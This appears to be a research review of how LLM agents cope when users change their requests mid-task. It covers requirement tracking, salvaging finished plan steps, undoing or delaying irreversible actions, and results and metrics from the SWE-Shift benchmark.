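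| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| No repair | 0.367 |
| Running summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
| Two-phase compaction (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| StateForge | 0.467 |
| True final requirements supplied | 0.549 |
| Final request in one message | 0.778 |

StateForge scored 0.100 higher than no repair, closing about a quarter of the gap to the single-message score. In a second run of the comparison, StateForge scored 0.428, while two plain recaps of the conversation, with the same number of model calls and the same token budget, scored 0.403 and 0.441. The differences from StateForge were well within chance, so its gain may come from repeating the main points near the end rather than from tracking them in a structured list.

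The tracker needs a reasonably capable model. With trackers of 9 billion parameters or more, scores were between 0.366 and 0.428, and the differences from the largest tracker were within chance. Scores fell to 0.156 with a 2-billion-parameter tracker and 0.312 with a 4-billion-parameter one, both below the 0.367 without a tracker in the first run. A wrong list can evidently be worse than none when it is placed where the model is most likely to follow it.

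Zhang and colleagues then tried distillation, in which a smaller model learns the skill from a larger one. In one experiment, a teacher model corrected the updates written by a 2-billion-parameter tracker, and the whole system's score rose from 0.266 to 0.445. In another, a 35-billion-parameter model learned to update the request in its own reasoning, without a separate tracker, and its score rose from 0.296 to 0.461. Its score on requests without changes fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.718. The experiments use different protocols, so scores can be compared only within each one.

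Patel also trained a small model to keep facts current in its notes, and its correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78. Patel stresses that the score nearly doubled, but the gain is six questions and comes from a single training run.

### Why a correct list is not enough

When Zhang and colleagues supplied the true final requirements, the score rose from 0.467 to 0.549, so errors in the list account for part of the loss. But the model still scored 0.229 lower than when it received the same requirements in a single message. The remaining difference must come from the conversation before the list, which the model could still read. Since a conversation of the same length without edits did little harm, the likely causes are the old instructions and the work the model did under them.

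Two other experiments found the same pattern. Laban and colleagues ended some conversations with a message that repeated every requirement. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, but it had scored 93 when the first message contained the whole task. Withdrawn instructions can't explain the shortfall, because the user had withdrawn nothing. The model's own earlier attempts are a more likely cause. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, GPT-5.5 received the correct current request at every turn. On database queries where the user switched tasks, this raised its success rate from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it achieved with a single message.

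In the hotel search, the correct list of requirements after "never mind the stars" is "centre; cheapest". The model can accept this list and still book the Alder from its old shortlist, because the list doesn't show that the shortlist depended on the star rating. StateForge removes conclusions like this shortlist from its own list but leaves them in the conversation. Wang and Sun's results suggest that labelling them "out of date" would have only a limited effect.

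The surest remedy is to remove the old conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users whose chat has gone wrong to ask the model to summarise everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary. Doing this for a maths problem or a short program loses almost nothing, but a hotel agent that started afresh would also lose its search results and would not know whether it had already booked the Alder.

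## What to do with work finished before the change

When the hotel user writes "I'd rather be near the airport", the agent could restart and repeat every search. It could also continue with its old plan and book the Alder, which the user no longer wants, or it could reuse only the finished steps that still fit. Chowdhury calls this last option salvage. The agent keeps a step if its result is still right, patches it if a small repair is enough, and otherwise discards it, recomputing the result only if the new request needs it.

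### The hotel search after each follow-up

Chowdhury represents a plan as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one step to another means that the second uses the first one's result. The hotel search is a simple chain in which the search feeds the location filter, which feeds the rating filter. The agent still has to sort by price and book.

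| Step | Result so far | "Also check the reviews" | "Never mind the stars" | "I'd rather be near the airport" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | all five hotels | keep | keep | keep |
| Location filter | Alder, Birch, Elm | keep | keep | discard and redo: Cedar, Dune |
| Rating filter | Alder, Elm | keep | discard | discard and redo: Cedar |
| Sort by price | not yet run | no change | patch: sort all the central hotels | run on the new list |

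The airport message doesn't change the required star rating, but the rating filter's result is still out of date because the filter ran on a list of central hotels. Finished steps can also need only a small change. If the agent has written up its shortlist with prices in euros and the user asks for dollars, the agent only has to convert the prices.

How much finished work the agent can still use depends on the order in which it worked. If it had filtered by rating first, it would have had a list of the Alder, the Cedar and the Elm before it considered location. The airport message would then have invalidated only the location filter, and the agent could have picked the Cedar from the rating list. Two plans that take the same amount of work for the original request can therefore differ in how much work a change requires.

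### Older theories of changing beliefs and plans

Chowdhury borrows from work on how to change a set of beliefs without giving up more than necessary. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) studied how to remove a statement from a theory and how to revise a theory to include a new one. They treat a theory as a set of statements that contains everything that follows logically from it, so removing one statement can require removing others that imply it.

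Philosophers call this model AGM, after its authors' initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists the rules, or postulates, that a revision must satisfy. The new statement must be in the result (Success), and the result may contain only what the old statements and the new one jointly imply (Inclusion). If the new statement doesn't contradict the old ones, the revision adds it to them (Vacuity). The result must be free of contradictions unless the new statement contradicts itself (Consistency).

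The Recovery postulate, which concerns removing beliefs, is disputed, and Chowdhury does not adopt it. It requires that someone who gives up a belief and then takes it back regains everything they lost with it. In one counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out the book is a novel and stops believing she had any child. When a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, the reader has no reason to believe again that she had a son and a daughter. A similar question arises if the hotel user drops the star rating and later reinstates it. The old shortlist fits the request again, but the agent would have to check whether the Alder still has a room.

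*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan, using Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Agents that stuck to their plans did better when the world changed slowly, because they lost little time to reconsidering. When it changed quickly, agents that reconsidered often could do better. An agent that learns of a change from a user's message only has to work out what the change affects, but it still has to decide how often to check for changes that nobody announces.

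### Requirements, dependencies and cost

In Chowdhury's model, each finished step has a sub-goal, a stored result and a cost already incurred. The support of a change δ, written supp(δ), is the set of requirements that the change adds, removes or replaces. If the user says "never mind the stars", the support contains only the requirement "at least four stars".

The software that runs the agent records which requirements each step used, which is the step's provenance. A step depends on a requirement if the requirement is in its own provenance or if any step that feeds it depends on that requirement. The rating filter used only the star requirement, but it also depends on the location through the location filter. The records are sound if they show that every step affected by a change δ depends on at least one requirement in supp(δ).

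Chowdhury adapts four AGM postulates and adds Minimality, which concerns cost.

| Postulate | What it requires | A violation after the airport message |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The final plan satisfies the new request | Booking the Alder |
| Inclusion | The agent reuses only results that are valid under the new request | Reusing the shortlist of Alder and Elm |
| Vacuity | Finished work that does not depend on the change stays as it is | Repeating the search of the whole city |
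| Consistency | No two results in the plan contradict each other | Combining a list of airport hotels with a shortlist of central ones |
| Minimality | No cheaper plan satisfies the new request | Starting again from nothing |

Chowdhury uses the same names as AGM but gives them different meanings. In AGM, inclusion limits what a person may believe after a revision, while in Chowdhury's version it limits what an agent may reuse.

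To score a method, Chowdhury calculates the share of the possible savings that it achieves:

savings = (cost of restart − cost of method) / (cost of restart − cost of oracle).

The oracle is a reference method that has the correct label for every finished step and a solver that finds the way to complete the plan with the least work. Suppose the hotel search takes 5 units of work and each filter or sort takes 1. After the user says "never mind the stars", a restart takes 7 units up to the booking (search, location filter, sort), while the oracle takes 1 for the sort. An agent that keeps the search but repeats the location filter takes 2, so its savings are (7 − 2) / (7 − 1) = 0.83. Savings are always 0 for a restart and 1 for the oracle. The formula doesn't measure whether the result is right, so Chowdhury reports correctness separately.

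### Why a rule for one step at a time fails

Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can sort finished steps one by one both safely (satisfying Inclusion) and at the lowest cost (satisfying Minimality) if its only information about a step is which requirement the step used and whether that requirement changed.

The proof compares two cases, illustrated here with the hotel search. In both, the user changes the location from the centre to the airport, and the agent's last finished step was checking star ratings.

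| | Step before the rating check | Result of the rating check | Correct label for the rating check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | The agent took all hotels from the website's section for four stars and above | Alder, Cedar, Elm | keep |
| Case B | The agent took all central hotels | Alder, Elm | discard |

In case A, neither step used the location, so both results are still valid. In case B, the list of central hotels is out of date, and so is everything the agent derived from it.

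The rule receives the same information about the rating check in both cases: the step used the star requirement, and that requirement has not changed. A fixed rule must therefore give the check the same label in both cases. If the label is keep, the rule reuses a stale shortlist in case B, and if it is patch or discard, the rule does unnecessary work in case A, so every label is wrong in one of the cases. A rule that chose the label at random would still be wrong some of the time in at least one case.

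The theorem is about missing information, so it does not apply to a language model that can read the whole conversation. A rule that also receives the status of the steps feeding the one in question can tell the two cases apart. Chowdhury proves that such a rule can be both safe and cheapest, given an exact solver for the remaining steps.

Another way to get the information is to split the work between a language model and ordinary software. The model reads the user's message once and identifies what changed, and the software follows the arrows from there and marks every step that depends on the change. Chowdhury proves that this design satisfies all five postulates if the model classifies the message correctly, the records are sound and the solver is exact.

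### Savings on CostBench

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find the cheapest sequence of tools for a travel task, such as choosing accommodation. Each tool depends on the results of earlier ones, and the costs are random. Some tools combine several steps, so several routes lead to the same result. When preferences changed midway, every tested model became less likely to follow the cheapest route exactly.

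Chowdhury reuses CostBench's tools and solver but creates new changes. Each of 120 requests gets three kinds of change, each at an early, middle and late point, for 1,080 cases. One kind replaces the user's preferences, so the candidates found so far are out of date. The other two only lengthen or shorten the chain of filtering steps, so the earlier steps remain valid.

| Method | Correct results | Share of possible savings | Stale results reused |
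|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on with the old plan | 0% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Keep everything | 67% | not applicable | 360 |
| Keep, patch or discard by fixed rule | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| GPT-4o judges each step | 100% | 0.44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o classifies the change once (300 paraphrased cases) | 100% | 0.90 | 0 |

The fixed rule's average cost was 67.95, 43% less than the 119.15 for a restart. It also got a perfect score, but this was nearly guaranteed because it had complete records and the same solver as the oracle. A third of the cases replace the preferences and leave little to reuse, so a test with more of them would show smaller savings. When 40 requests each went through four changes in a row, the rule gave correct results every time at 58% of the total cost of restarting.

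When GPT-4o judged each step separately, it never reused a stale result, but it discarded so much good work that it recovered only 44% of the possible savings. When it decided once whether the user had changed the goal or only the number of steps, it recovered all the savings in 60 cases with standard wording, and 90% with paraphrased messages and no explicit numbers. All its mistakes came from reading "that's more than I need" as a new preference, which wasted work but didn't produce wrong answers. GPT-4o mini also recovered 90% with a single classification, but none when it judged step by step.

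### Checklists and synthetic graphs

The gap between the two designs nearly disappeared on tasks from *STT-Arena*. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which the environment changes midway, for example when ticket prices move, and code checks the final state against a list of conditions. Chowdhury turns these conditions into sub-goals and has the user add, drop or rewrite them. In 1,110 cases where the user added or dropped sub-goals, the fixed rule recomputed an average of 3.05 sub-goals, compared with 6.08 for a restart, and always reached a correct result.

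In each of 150 revision cases, a language model rewrote one finished sub-goal into a conflicting one. GPT-4o, judging one step at a time, recovered 98.5% of the possible savings and gave one wrong answer. This weakens Chowdhury's general claim that step-by-step judgment is unreliable. Checklist items may rarely depend on one another, in which case a judge loses little by looking at them separately.

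Chowdhury also generated 188 graphs, with 631 steps in total, in which steps do depend on one another. Each step has a one-line description of how it used some aspect of a business. If that aspect changes, a step that only formatted it needs a patch, and a step that computed with it is stale. In a third of the graphs, at least one step becomes invalid only because an earlier step did. The table shows the share of possible savings, with the number of stale results reused in brackets.

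| What the model does | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each step alone | 0.28 (30) | 0.00 (0) | 0.04 (1) |
| Judges each step, knowing the status of the feeding steps | 0.52 (2) | 0.60 (17) | 0.15 (0) |
| Classifies the change once, and software does the rest | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) |

As the theorem suggests, GPT-4o reused far fewer stale results once it received the status of the steps that fed into them. But it still recovered only about half of the savings, so missing information was not its only problem. The patch label also matters in these graphs, since a method with only the keep and discard labels would recover 76% of the savings even if it assigned every label correctly.

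All three models scored perfectly when they made a single classification, but that design also left them much less to do. The model only has to identify what changed, and the software uses the recorded dependencies to work out which steps to keep, patch or discard. A model that judges each step has to infer this from the description. Chowdhury reports no test of a judge that receives the whole graph and labels all the steps together, which would have the same information without the rules.

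Chowdhury concludes that how well a model salvages finished work depends more on its assigned role than on its ability. The evidence comes from a single-author paper and three models released in 2024 and 2025, only two of which served as judges in the CostBench and STT-Arena tests. The instruction changes follow templates or paraphrase them, and none comes from real users. A real message may combine two edits or leave the edit unclear, as when the hotel user asks for "somewhere a bit quieter". If the model misclassifies such a message, the software carries the mistake to every step that depends on it.

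### Keeping the website and resetting the conversation

In these tests, a solver completed the plan once the labels were in place. Chowdhury also ran GPT-5 on 120 STT-Arena cases in which the agent had to finish the task with real tool calls. When it continued in the existing environment with its full message history, it passed 11% of the cases, the same as after a restart. It passed 52% when it continued in the same environment with a fresh conversation that listed only what was done and what remained. It also made 41% fewer tool calls, though this figure comes from only 12 cases.

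For the hotel agent, the fresh conversation might read "The search is finished and found five hotels. Nothing is booked yet. The remaining task is to find and book the cheapest hotel near the airport with at least four stars." The agent would keep its search results without rereading its old shortlist. This fits the StateForge results, in which a correct list of requirements helped less while the old conversation remained in the agent's context.

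Some of the gain may come from the clear list of remaining work that the fresh conversation gave the agent, rather than from saved work. In the VitaBench experiment, such a list helped even compared with runs in which nobody had changed their mind. A fairer comparison would give the restarted agent an equally clear list. STT-Arena's check functions already divide each task into sub-goals, whereas an ordinary agent would have to write the list itself and could get it wrong.

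### When the records are incomplete

In Chowdhury's tests, the software generates each operation together with the one requirement that governs it, so the records are complete without extra work. Ordinary agents leave gaps in their records. Suppose the hotel agent chose a website that lists only upmarket hotels because the user wanted four stars, but never recorded the reason. When the user drops the four-star requirement, the software keeps the search, so the Birch never appears. Chowdhury suggests treating an undeclared dependency as a dependency on everything, which is safe but leads the agent to discard more work.

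In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) had language models reconstruct the dependencies from what an agent had read. The test has 120 artificial workflows in procurement, scheduling and resource allocation, and the facts in each change four times. For example, a supplier might become ineligible. The user's wishes stay the same, but the agent still has to decide which conclusions to redo. The table shows how often the whole plan was correct after a change, and the total cost compared with recomputing everything.

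| Method | GPT-6 Luna: correct | GPT-6 Luna: cost | GPT-6.1 Sol: correct | GPT-6.1 Sol: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | 99.4% | baseline | 100% | baseline |
| Reconstructed dependencies | 87.6% | 3% lower | 73.3% | 10% lower |
| Verified dependencies | 98.0% | 42% lower | 100% | 44% lower |

With verified dependencies, the savings are close to Chowdhury's 43%, but Retinraj does not count the work of verifying them. Reconstructing the dependencies used up most of the savings and introduced errors. When Retinraj removed about 30% of the reconstructed dependencies, neither model produced a correct plan for any of the 30 workflows tested.

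Many of the missing dependencies concerned alternatives. An agent that finds supplier A eligible has no reason to read about suppliers B and C, so when A drops out, the graph contains nothing about replacements. When the model that reconstructed the dependencies also received a directory of all available records, Sol's plans were all correct on 60 new workflows, but this cost only 4% less than full recomputation. Luna's plans were correct 84.8% of the time.

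The error in the hotel's rating filter also occurs in stored memories. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested agents that publish software packages, models and datasets and remember the results of earlier checks. Agents that stored each fact separately published 62% of the objects whose failure lay in a dependency, although every stored result was true when recorded. Deleting all stored results after any failure was as safe as tracking the dependencies but required 32% more checks.

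Software can also decide how much work to discard based on how good its records are. In *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the software records what each step reads while it runs. With complete records, it redoes only the affected steps. If it can identify only the earliest conflict, it redoes everything after that point. Otherwise, it restarts. It also handles changes that arrive while steps are running, which Chowdhury's method excludes. It stops the affected steps, lets the others finish and checks their results again before using them.

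With complete records, REVISE made 41% to 56% fewer model calls than a full restart, and 31% to 44% fewer than redoing everything after the earliest conflict. In 48 cases without detailed records, it did no better than a restart. Users may also notice a smaller difference than the reduction in model calls. In one application, median completion time was only 5.9% shorter than when the software redid everything after the earliest conflict, because the saved steps often run in parallel with others that still have to finish.

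Qi and colleagues also looked for reusable work in 30 cases from real coding sessions in which a message was waiting while the agent worked. Twenty of these messages changed the request. In ten of the 20, the agent would mainly have had to redo everything after a certain point. Only six seemed to leave a separate branch of work intact, and the transcripts could not confirm that those branches were independent. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how common such branches are, but it suggests that many real changes leave less to salvage than changes to the synthetic graphs do.

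### Actions that cannot be undone

Chowdhury's method assumes that discarding a result has no consequences. That is true of a shortlist, which the agent can ignore, but not of a booking. Suppose the agent has already reserved the Alder when the user asks for a hotel near the airport instead. Removing the booking from the plan does not cancel it, so if the agent then books the Cedar, the user has two rooms. Restarting the task leads to the same mistake, so it is no longer the safe fallback it was on CostBench.

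The agent also needs the option of compensating for the earlier action, for example by cancelling the Alder. Cancelling has its own cost, and if the Alder's rate is non-refundable, the user may prefer to keep the room. The user may therefore not want the cheapest plan that meets the new request, so the agent should ask before cancelling. The proofs do not cover side effects that discarding cannot undo, which Chowdhury names as a limit of the method.

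In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions into four classes and argue that an agent can adapt to changes only as far as it can reverse its actions. The hotel examples are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Repeating the action has no further effect | Searching for hotels |
| Reversible | The agent can restore the earlier state | Adding a hotel to a list of favourites |
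| Compensable | A second action makes up for the first | Cancelling a booking for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing can take the action back | Emailing the hotel's address to a colleague |

The line between compensable and irreversible actions is debatable. *Atomix* (2026) treats a charge as compensable because the agent can refund it, while *CoAgent* (2026) classifies a payment as irreversible. Both views are reasonable, since a refund returns the money but does not erase the transaction. Both papers treat a sent email as irreversible.

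Even a reversible action may need information saved in advance. A deleted database can't be reconstructed from what remains in the system, so before they act, the tools in CoAgent save whatever a later undo will need. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), besides an undo command, the agent needs the earlier state, permission to restore it, a verified recovery path, and protection for any work done since. For example, if the user has edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy would delete the user's edits.

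When an action can't be undone, the remaining protection is to delay it. Atomix holds emails and similar effects until the software confirms that the workflow will go through. In tests with five causes of cancelled work, such as a failed tool or a timeout, it sent no unwanted emails, while a method that relied on compensation afterwards sent them in four of the five cases.

Delaying an action helps only if the user changes their mind before the agent carries it out. Waiting can also do harm, since another guest may take the last room at the Alder before the agent books it.

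## How user changes differ from faults in the environment

If another guest takes the last room at the Alder while the agent waits, the agent has to find a different hotel, but the user still wants what they asked for. Many agent tests include environment faults like this. An agent that copes with them may not cope with a user who changes their mind. Two tests from 2026, SWE-Shift and Gaia2, help to check this because each contains several kinds of disturbance.

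### A failed search and a changed destination

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest central hotel with at least four stars. In one run, the agent's search call fails with the error "service unavailable". In another, the search and both filters succeed, and then the user writes "I'd rather be near the airport".

| | The search call fails | The user changes the destination |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The search tool; the request stays the same | The request; the website and its hotels stay the same |
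| Error signal | The tool returns an error | None; every call works before and after the message |
| Old success check (one booking, at the Alder) | Still right | Passes an agent that ignores the user and fails one that listens |
| Recovery | Repeat the search or find another way to do it, then book the Alder | Redo the location and rating filters, then book the Cedar |

The agent can't overlook the failed search for long, because without a list of hotels it has nothing to book. But it can easily carry on with the old plan after the airport message, because the website still accepts the booking at the Alder and returns an ordinary confirmation.

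A fault in the environment, such as a failed search, leaves the right answer unchanged. The test builder can therefore score the disturbed run and its control run with the same checker, and any drop in success comes from the fault or from chance. A change in the user's request can change the right answer. For example, if the user asks mid-task for a hotel near the airport, the correct booking changes from the Alder to the Cedar. The Cedar might be easier or harder to book even for an agent that received the airport request at the start, so a difference in success between the two runs may not come from the mid-task change.

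Not every case fits the table, and knowing who caused a disturbance isn't enough to tell how it will affect the agent. A fault in the environment may produce no error, as when a page shows old prices. If the Alder sells out, the earlier check is wrong even though the user has said nothing. A user can also change the environment directly. In *SWE-Touch*, the user's edit to the code caused the drop in success, not the message that came with it.

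In 1992, Katsuno and Mendelzon drew a similar distinction for knowledge bases, between updating one because the world has changed and revising it because new information has arrived about the same world. The Alder selling out would call for an update, while learning that it only ever had three stars would call for a revision. Huang and colleagues use this distinction to separate changes in the agent's surroundings from requirements that existed all along but only now become visible. When the user comes to prefer the airport, the goal changes, but the hotels and the facts about them stay the same.

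### Two continuations from one saved run

SWE-Shift, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests coding agents on all of these changes with one procedure. Its 120 scenarios start from real programming issues in 17 code repositories. A scenario runs as follows:

1. The agent works on the issue for a set number of actions.
2. The software saves the code, the conversation, the available tools and the settings.
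3. The software restores this saved state twice. In the Clean continuation, the agent goes on undisturbed. In the Shifted continuation, the software makes a change.
4. Code checks the Clean result against the original conditions and the Shifted result against the updated ones.

In one scenario, the agent has to add a power function to the arithmetic operations of Druid, a database system. In the Shifted continuation, a maintainer has meanwhile put a lock around the list of operations so that two processes can't alter it at the same time. The agent has to add the new function to the locked list without removing the lock. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the maintainer's code, registered the function correctly and passed.

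SWE-Shift's two continuations share everything up to the change, including any mistakes the agent has already made, so it can compare what the same agent does from the same position with and without the change. InterruptBench instead replays the agent's earlier actions on the website, and its control agent works from the beginning.

The software tests each scenario at nine positions, which gives 1,080 pairs of continuations for each system. Huang and colleagues find the first action in a reference solution that the change could make wrong, and spread the nine positions over the actions before it. If there are 20 such actions, the change comes after the tested agent has taken 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 actions. An agent that works at the same pace as the reference solution has done little by then that it would have to undo, so the test is less informative about reusing finished work than Chowdhury's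 experiments.

The Shifted continuation also has to pass more checks. Both continuations must solve the task, preserve behaviour that should remain, avoid forbidden effects and use no more than one million tokens. After a change, the agent must also look at the current state before its first edit and again after its last, and complete any recovery steps in the right order. An agent that guesses the right code without looking fails. Some of the measured drop may therefore come from these extra requirements.

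### Paired success and conditional retention

For each pair of continuations, let C be 1 if the Clean one succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S be the same for the Shifted one. The product C × S is 1 only if both succeed. Huang and colleagues derive two measures from it:

paired success rate = average of C × S over all pairs

conditional retention rate = sum of C × S / sum of C.

In an invented example with five pairs, the results might be as follows.

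| Pair | C | S | C × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Clean success is 3 of 5 (60%), Shifted success is 2 of 5 (40%), paired success is 1 of 5 (20%), and conditional retention is 1 of 3 (33%). The agent lost two of its three Clean successes when the change arrived, but Clean and Shifted success differ by only 20 points because it succeeded in Pair 4 only with the change.

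An agent sometimes finishes before the change is due. If the software confirms that the work is correct, the pair counts fully towards paired success but not towards conditional retention. If this had happened in pair 5, paired success would be 40%. The published figures weight the 12 kinds of change equally.

### A drop in all 17 systems

All 17 systems succeeded less often with a change than without one. The table shows eight of them, in percent.

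| System | Clean | Shifted | Paired success | Conditional retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35 | 24.79 | 20.34 | 30.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01 | 18.33 | 16.88 | 26.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76 | 16.09 | 14.78 | 26.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22 | 12.56 | 11.30 | 23.94 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41 | 12.09 | 8.20 | 25.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37 | 10.29 | 8.83 | 29.15 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50 | 7.97 | 7.10 | 34.63 |
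| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.71 | 4.12 | 2.10 | 14.97 |

Stronger systems solved many more of the original tasks, but after a change they retained about the same share of their successes as weaker systems. Conditional retention was between 21% and 35% for 15 of the 17 systems. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest retention, although its Clean success was less than a third of Astra's.

The drop within each system is more reliable than the differences between systems, because both continuations of a system ran under the same conditions. The four strongest systems ran in their makers' own coding apps, while Huang and colleagues hosted the other 13 models themselves and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens.

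Chance can still affect the results of the paired design. Astra's Shifted success was 24.79%, but its paired success was 20.34%, so almost a fifth of its Shifted successes came from pairs in which it had failed without the change. For Kimi-K3, the share was about a third. Some changes may have helped, for example by adding code that the agent could use, and sometimes the agent may have been luckier on one attempt than on the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the models' randomness. Running the Clean continuation twice would show how many successes disappear without any change, and only losses beyond that number could be attributed to the change.

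### Code, requirements and evidence

Huang and colleagues sort the changes into 12 families of ten scenarios each. Seven families concern the workspace (F01 to F07), three concern the requirements (F08 to F10), and two concern the evidence the agent relies on (F11 and F12). The paper discusses individual scores for seven of the 12 families.

| Family | What changes | Paired success |
|---|---|---|
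| F01, user implementation | The user adds valid code where the agent is working | Kimi-K3 63.5%, Fable 5.1 60.8% |
| F04, indirect collaborator | A colleague changes code on which the agent's part depends | Astra 57.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.3% |
| F05, runtime and resources | A process, lock, port or cache changes | 0% for 16 systems, 0.6% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
| F06, tool and session | A tool, permission or session changes, so earlier calls no longer work | 0% for all 17 systems |
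| F07, external effects | An outside action has a different result from the one its response suggests | 0% for 13 systems, Astra 22.1%, GLM-5.3-Flash 18.5% |
| F08, disclosure | A requirement that applied all along becomes visible | 0% for 13 systems, Fable 5.1 16.2%, Astra 14.9% |
| F11, stale evidence | A test result or other observation describes an earlier state | 0% for all 17 systems |

The families most like ordinary environment faults, with broken sessions and moved processes, produced the lowest scores. Most systems also failed every disclosure scenario, but a few strong ones did not. User changes are therefore not uniformly harder than environment faults. Environment faults are not uniformly harder either, because a colleague's change to the code is also a change in the environment, and Astra succeeded in more than half of those cases. Scores within the workspace group ranged from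 0% to over 60%, which is too wide a range for a single average to describe.

Corrective feedback (F09) and goal revision (F10) come closest to the mid-task changes in tests such as DynaRev. Huang and colleagues don't single out either one in their discussion. Since every family has the same weight, Astra's overall score implies an average of about 25% for its remaining six families, which include these two. The cases Huang and colleagues audited with GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, though there are only two per family.

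In both F09 cases, Sol passed without the change and failed with it. The scikit-learn task was to add a software package to a version report, and a second reviewer then asked for it to appear immediately after another entry. Sol put it in the right place but failed because it also edited a test file, which the checks did not allow. In the Fluentd case, a reviewer wanted the log-collection program to write less alarming messages during shutdown and still handle failed deliveries as before. Sol changed the messages but lost the failure handling. The Fluentd failure is a clear error, while the scikit-learn failure depends on how strictly the checker limits what an agent may edit.

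In both F10 cases, Sol failed whether or not the user changed the request. In one, the user first asked for Pylint, a code-checking tool, to skip its search for duplicate code when a setting was zero. The user then asked that Pylint not even read the files in that case. Sol stopped the reading in one place, but the checker found that the tool still compared code. Sol seems to have applied the revision too narrowly, but since it also failed the original task, the case can't show that the revision caused the failure.

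The same problem affects the two families in which every system scored zero. Paired success requires a Clean success, so a system that can't solve the undisturbed scenario scores zero however disruptive the change is. Sol failed the Clean continuation in all four audited F06 and F11 cases. Huang and colleagues compare the families by paired success without showing each family's Clean success alongside it. The zeros may therefore reflect extremely disruptive changes, scenarios that are difficult from the start, or both.

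Some of the zeros for stale evidence may also come from procedural requirements. In the audited scikit-learn case, the route to the task's evidence had switched to an old copy. Sol restored the route and correctly added the missing package. The code was right, but the run failed because Sol was required to fetch the evidence again and didn't. This requirement is reasonable in work where an outdated test result could hide a fault, but it doesn't measure whether the agent delivers what the user wants.

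### Passing tests and a late cancellation

In the fourth family, a Django case shows why the original tests are not enough after a change. The agent had to make Django, a framework for building websites, cancel out pairs of instructions that add and then remove the same database index. While it worked, a collaborator added a function that decides when such pairs may cancel, for other code to use as well. Sol first called the function, then deleted it and compared the two instructions directly. All 39 original tests passed because they came from a version of the code without the function. The additional check detected that the function was missing.

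An agent can complete its task and still damage other work, like one that books the right hotel room but cancels a colleague's booking. Such damage was common in the audit. Sol failed 20 of the 24 Shifted continuations, and in nine of those its code passed the check on the task itself. The nine cases include changes to the workspace, the requirements and the evidence. Checks for lost work are therefore as necessary after a user's message as after a fault.

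In one case, Sol was repairing the way Astropy, a library for astronomers, passes on documentation. An outside action connected with the repair, saving a snapshot, had already gone through when the task's status changed to "cancelled". Sol read the status in a log of outside actions, issued the command that compensates for the snapshot, and checked the log again to confirm that the command had worked. The checks on the cancellation and the compensation passed, but the check on the state of the code failed.

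The Astropy verdict is harder to accept than the Django one. In both audited cancellation cases, the evaluator also counted the missing repair against the agent, although the log recorded that the task had been cancelled. A person who cancels a job doesn't usually expect the worker to finish it. The case does show that undoing an outside action and cleaning up the code are separate duties, and that an agent can do one without the other.

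The cancellation also shows that the two kinds of disturbance can overlap. Huang and colleagues class it as a workspace change because the agent has to discover what an outside action did, but the person who sent it has changed their mind.

### Later changes and cleaner histories

The strongest systems did worse when the change came late. Huang and colleagues compared average paired success at the last three positions with the average at the first three. Success fell by 20 points for Astra, 15 for Fable 5.1, 13 for Sol and 12 for Opus 5. It rose slightly for several weaker systems, by 3 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, 2.2 for Kimi-K2.6 and 1.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In InterruptBench, by contrast, Opus 4.5 did worst with the earliest message.

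The larger drops for stronger agents don't yet show that they commit more firmly to a plan, because their scores had further to fall. A system that averages 7% can't lose 20 points. Positions are also measured in actions instead of progress, so after the same number of actions one agent may have finished most of its edits while another is still reading files. The budget of one million tokens also includes everything the model rereads at each step, so a conversation of 50,000 tokens uses it up in 20 calls. When a change comes late, the conversation is longer and the agent has fewer steps left to respond, which would also lower Clean success at those positions.

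In an experiment with five systems, each doubling of the token budget, up to four million, raised paired success by between 0.8 and 2.7 points. Going from four million to sixteen million added less than 0.3 points in total, and no system got above 12%. Running out of tokens explains some failures, but not most.

Managing what the agent knows helped more. Huang and colleagues cumulatively added three aids to the same five systems: a notice that something had changed, a read-only view of the current state, and removal of the conversation from before the change. Together, the aids raised paired success by 6 to 9 points, to 11–18%. Removing the old conversation brought the largest gain in four of the five systems, including 5.5 points for MiniMax-M2.7. Qwen3.8-27B gained slightly more from the view of the current state.

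This resembles the results for withdrawn instructions, where agents did better with a fresh conversation than with a correct list placed after the old one. In most SWE-Shift scenarios, though, the user hasn't withdrawn anything. Old text can evidently harm an agent when it describes an outdated state of the code, as well as when it contains a superseded instruction. Because each aid was added to the previous ones, the experiment doesn't show what removing the conversation would achieve without the notice and the current state.

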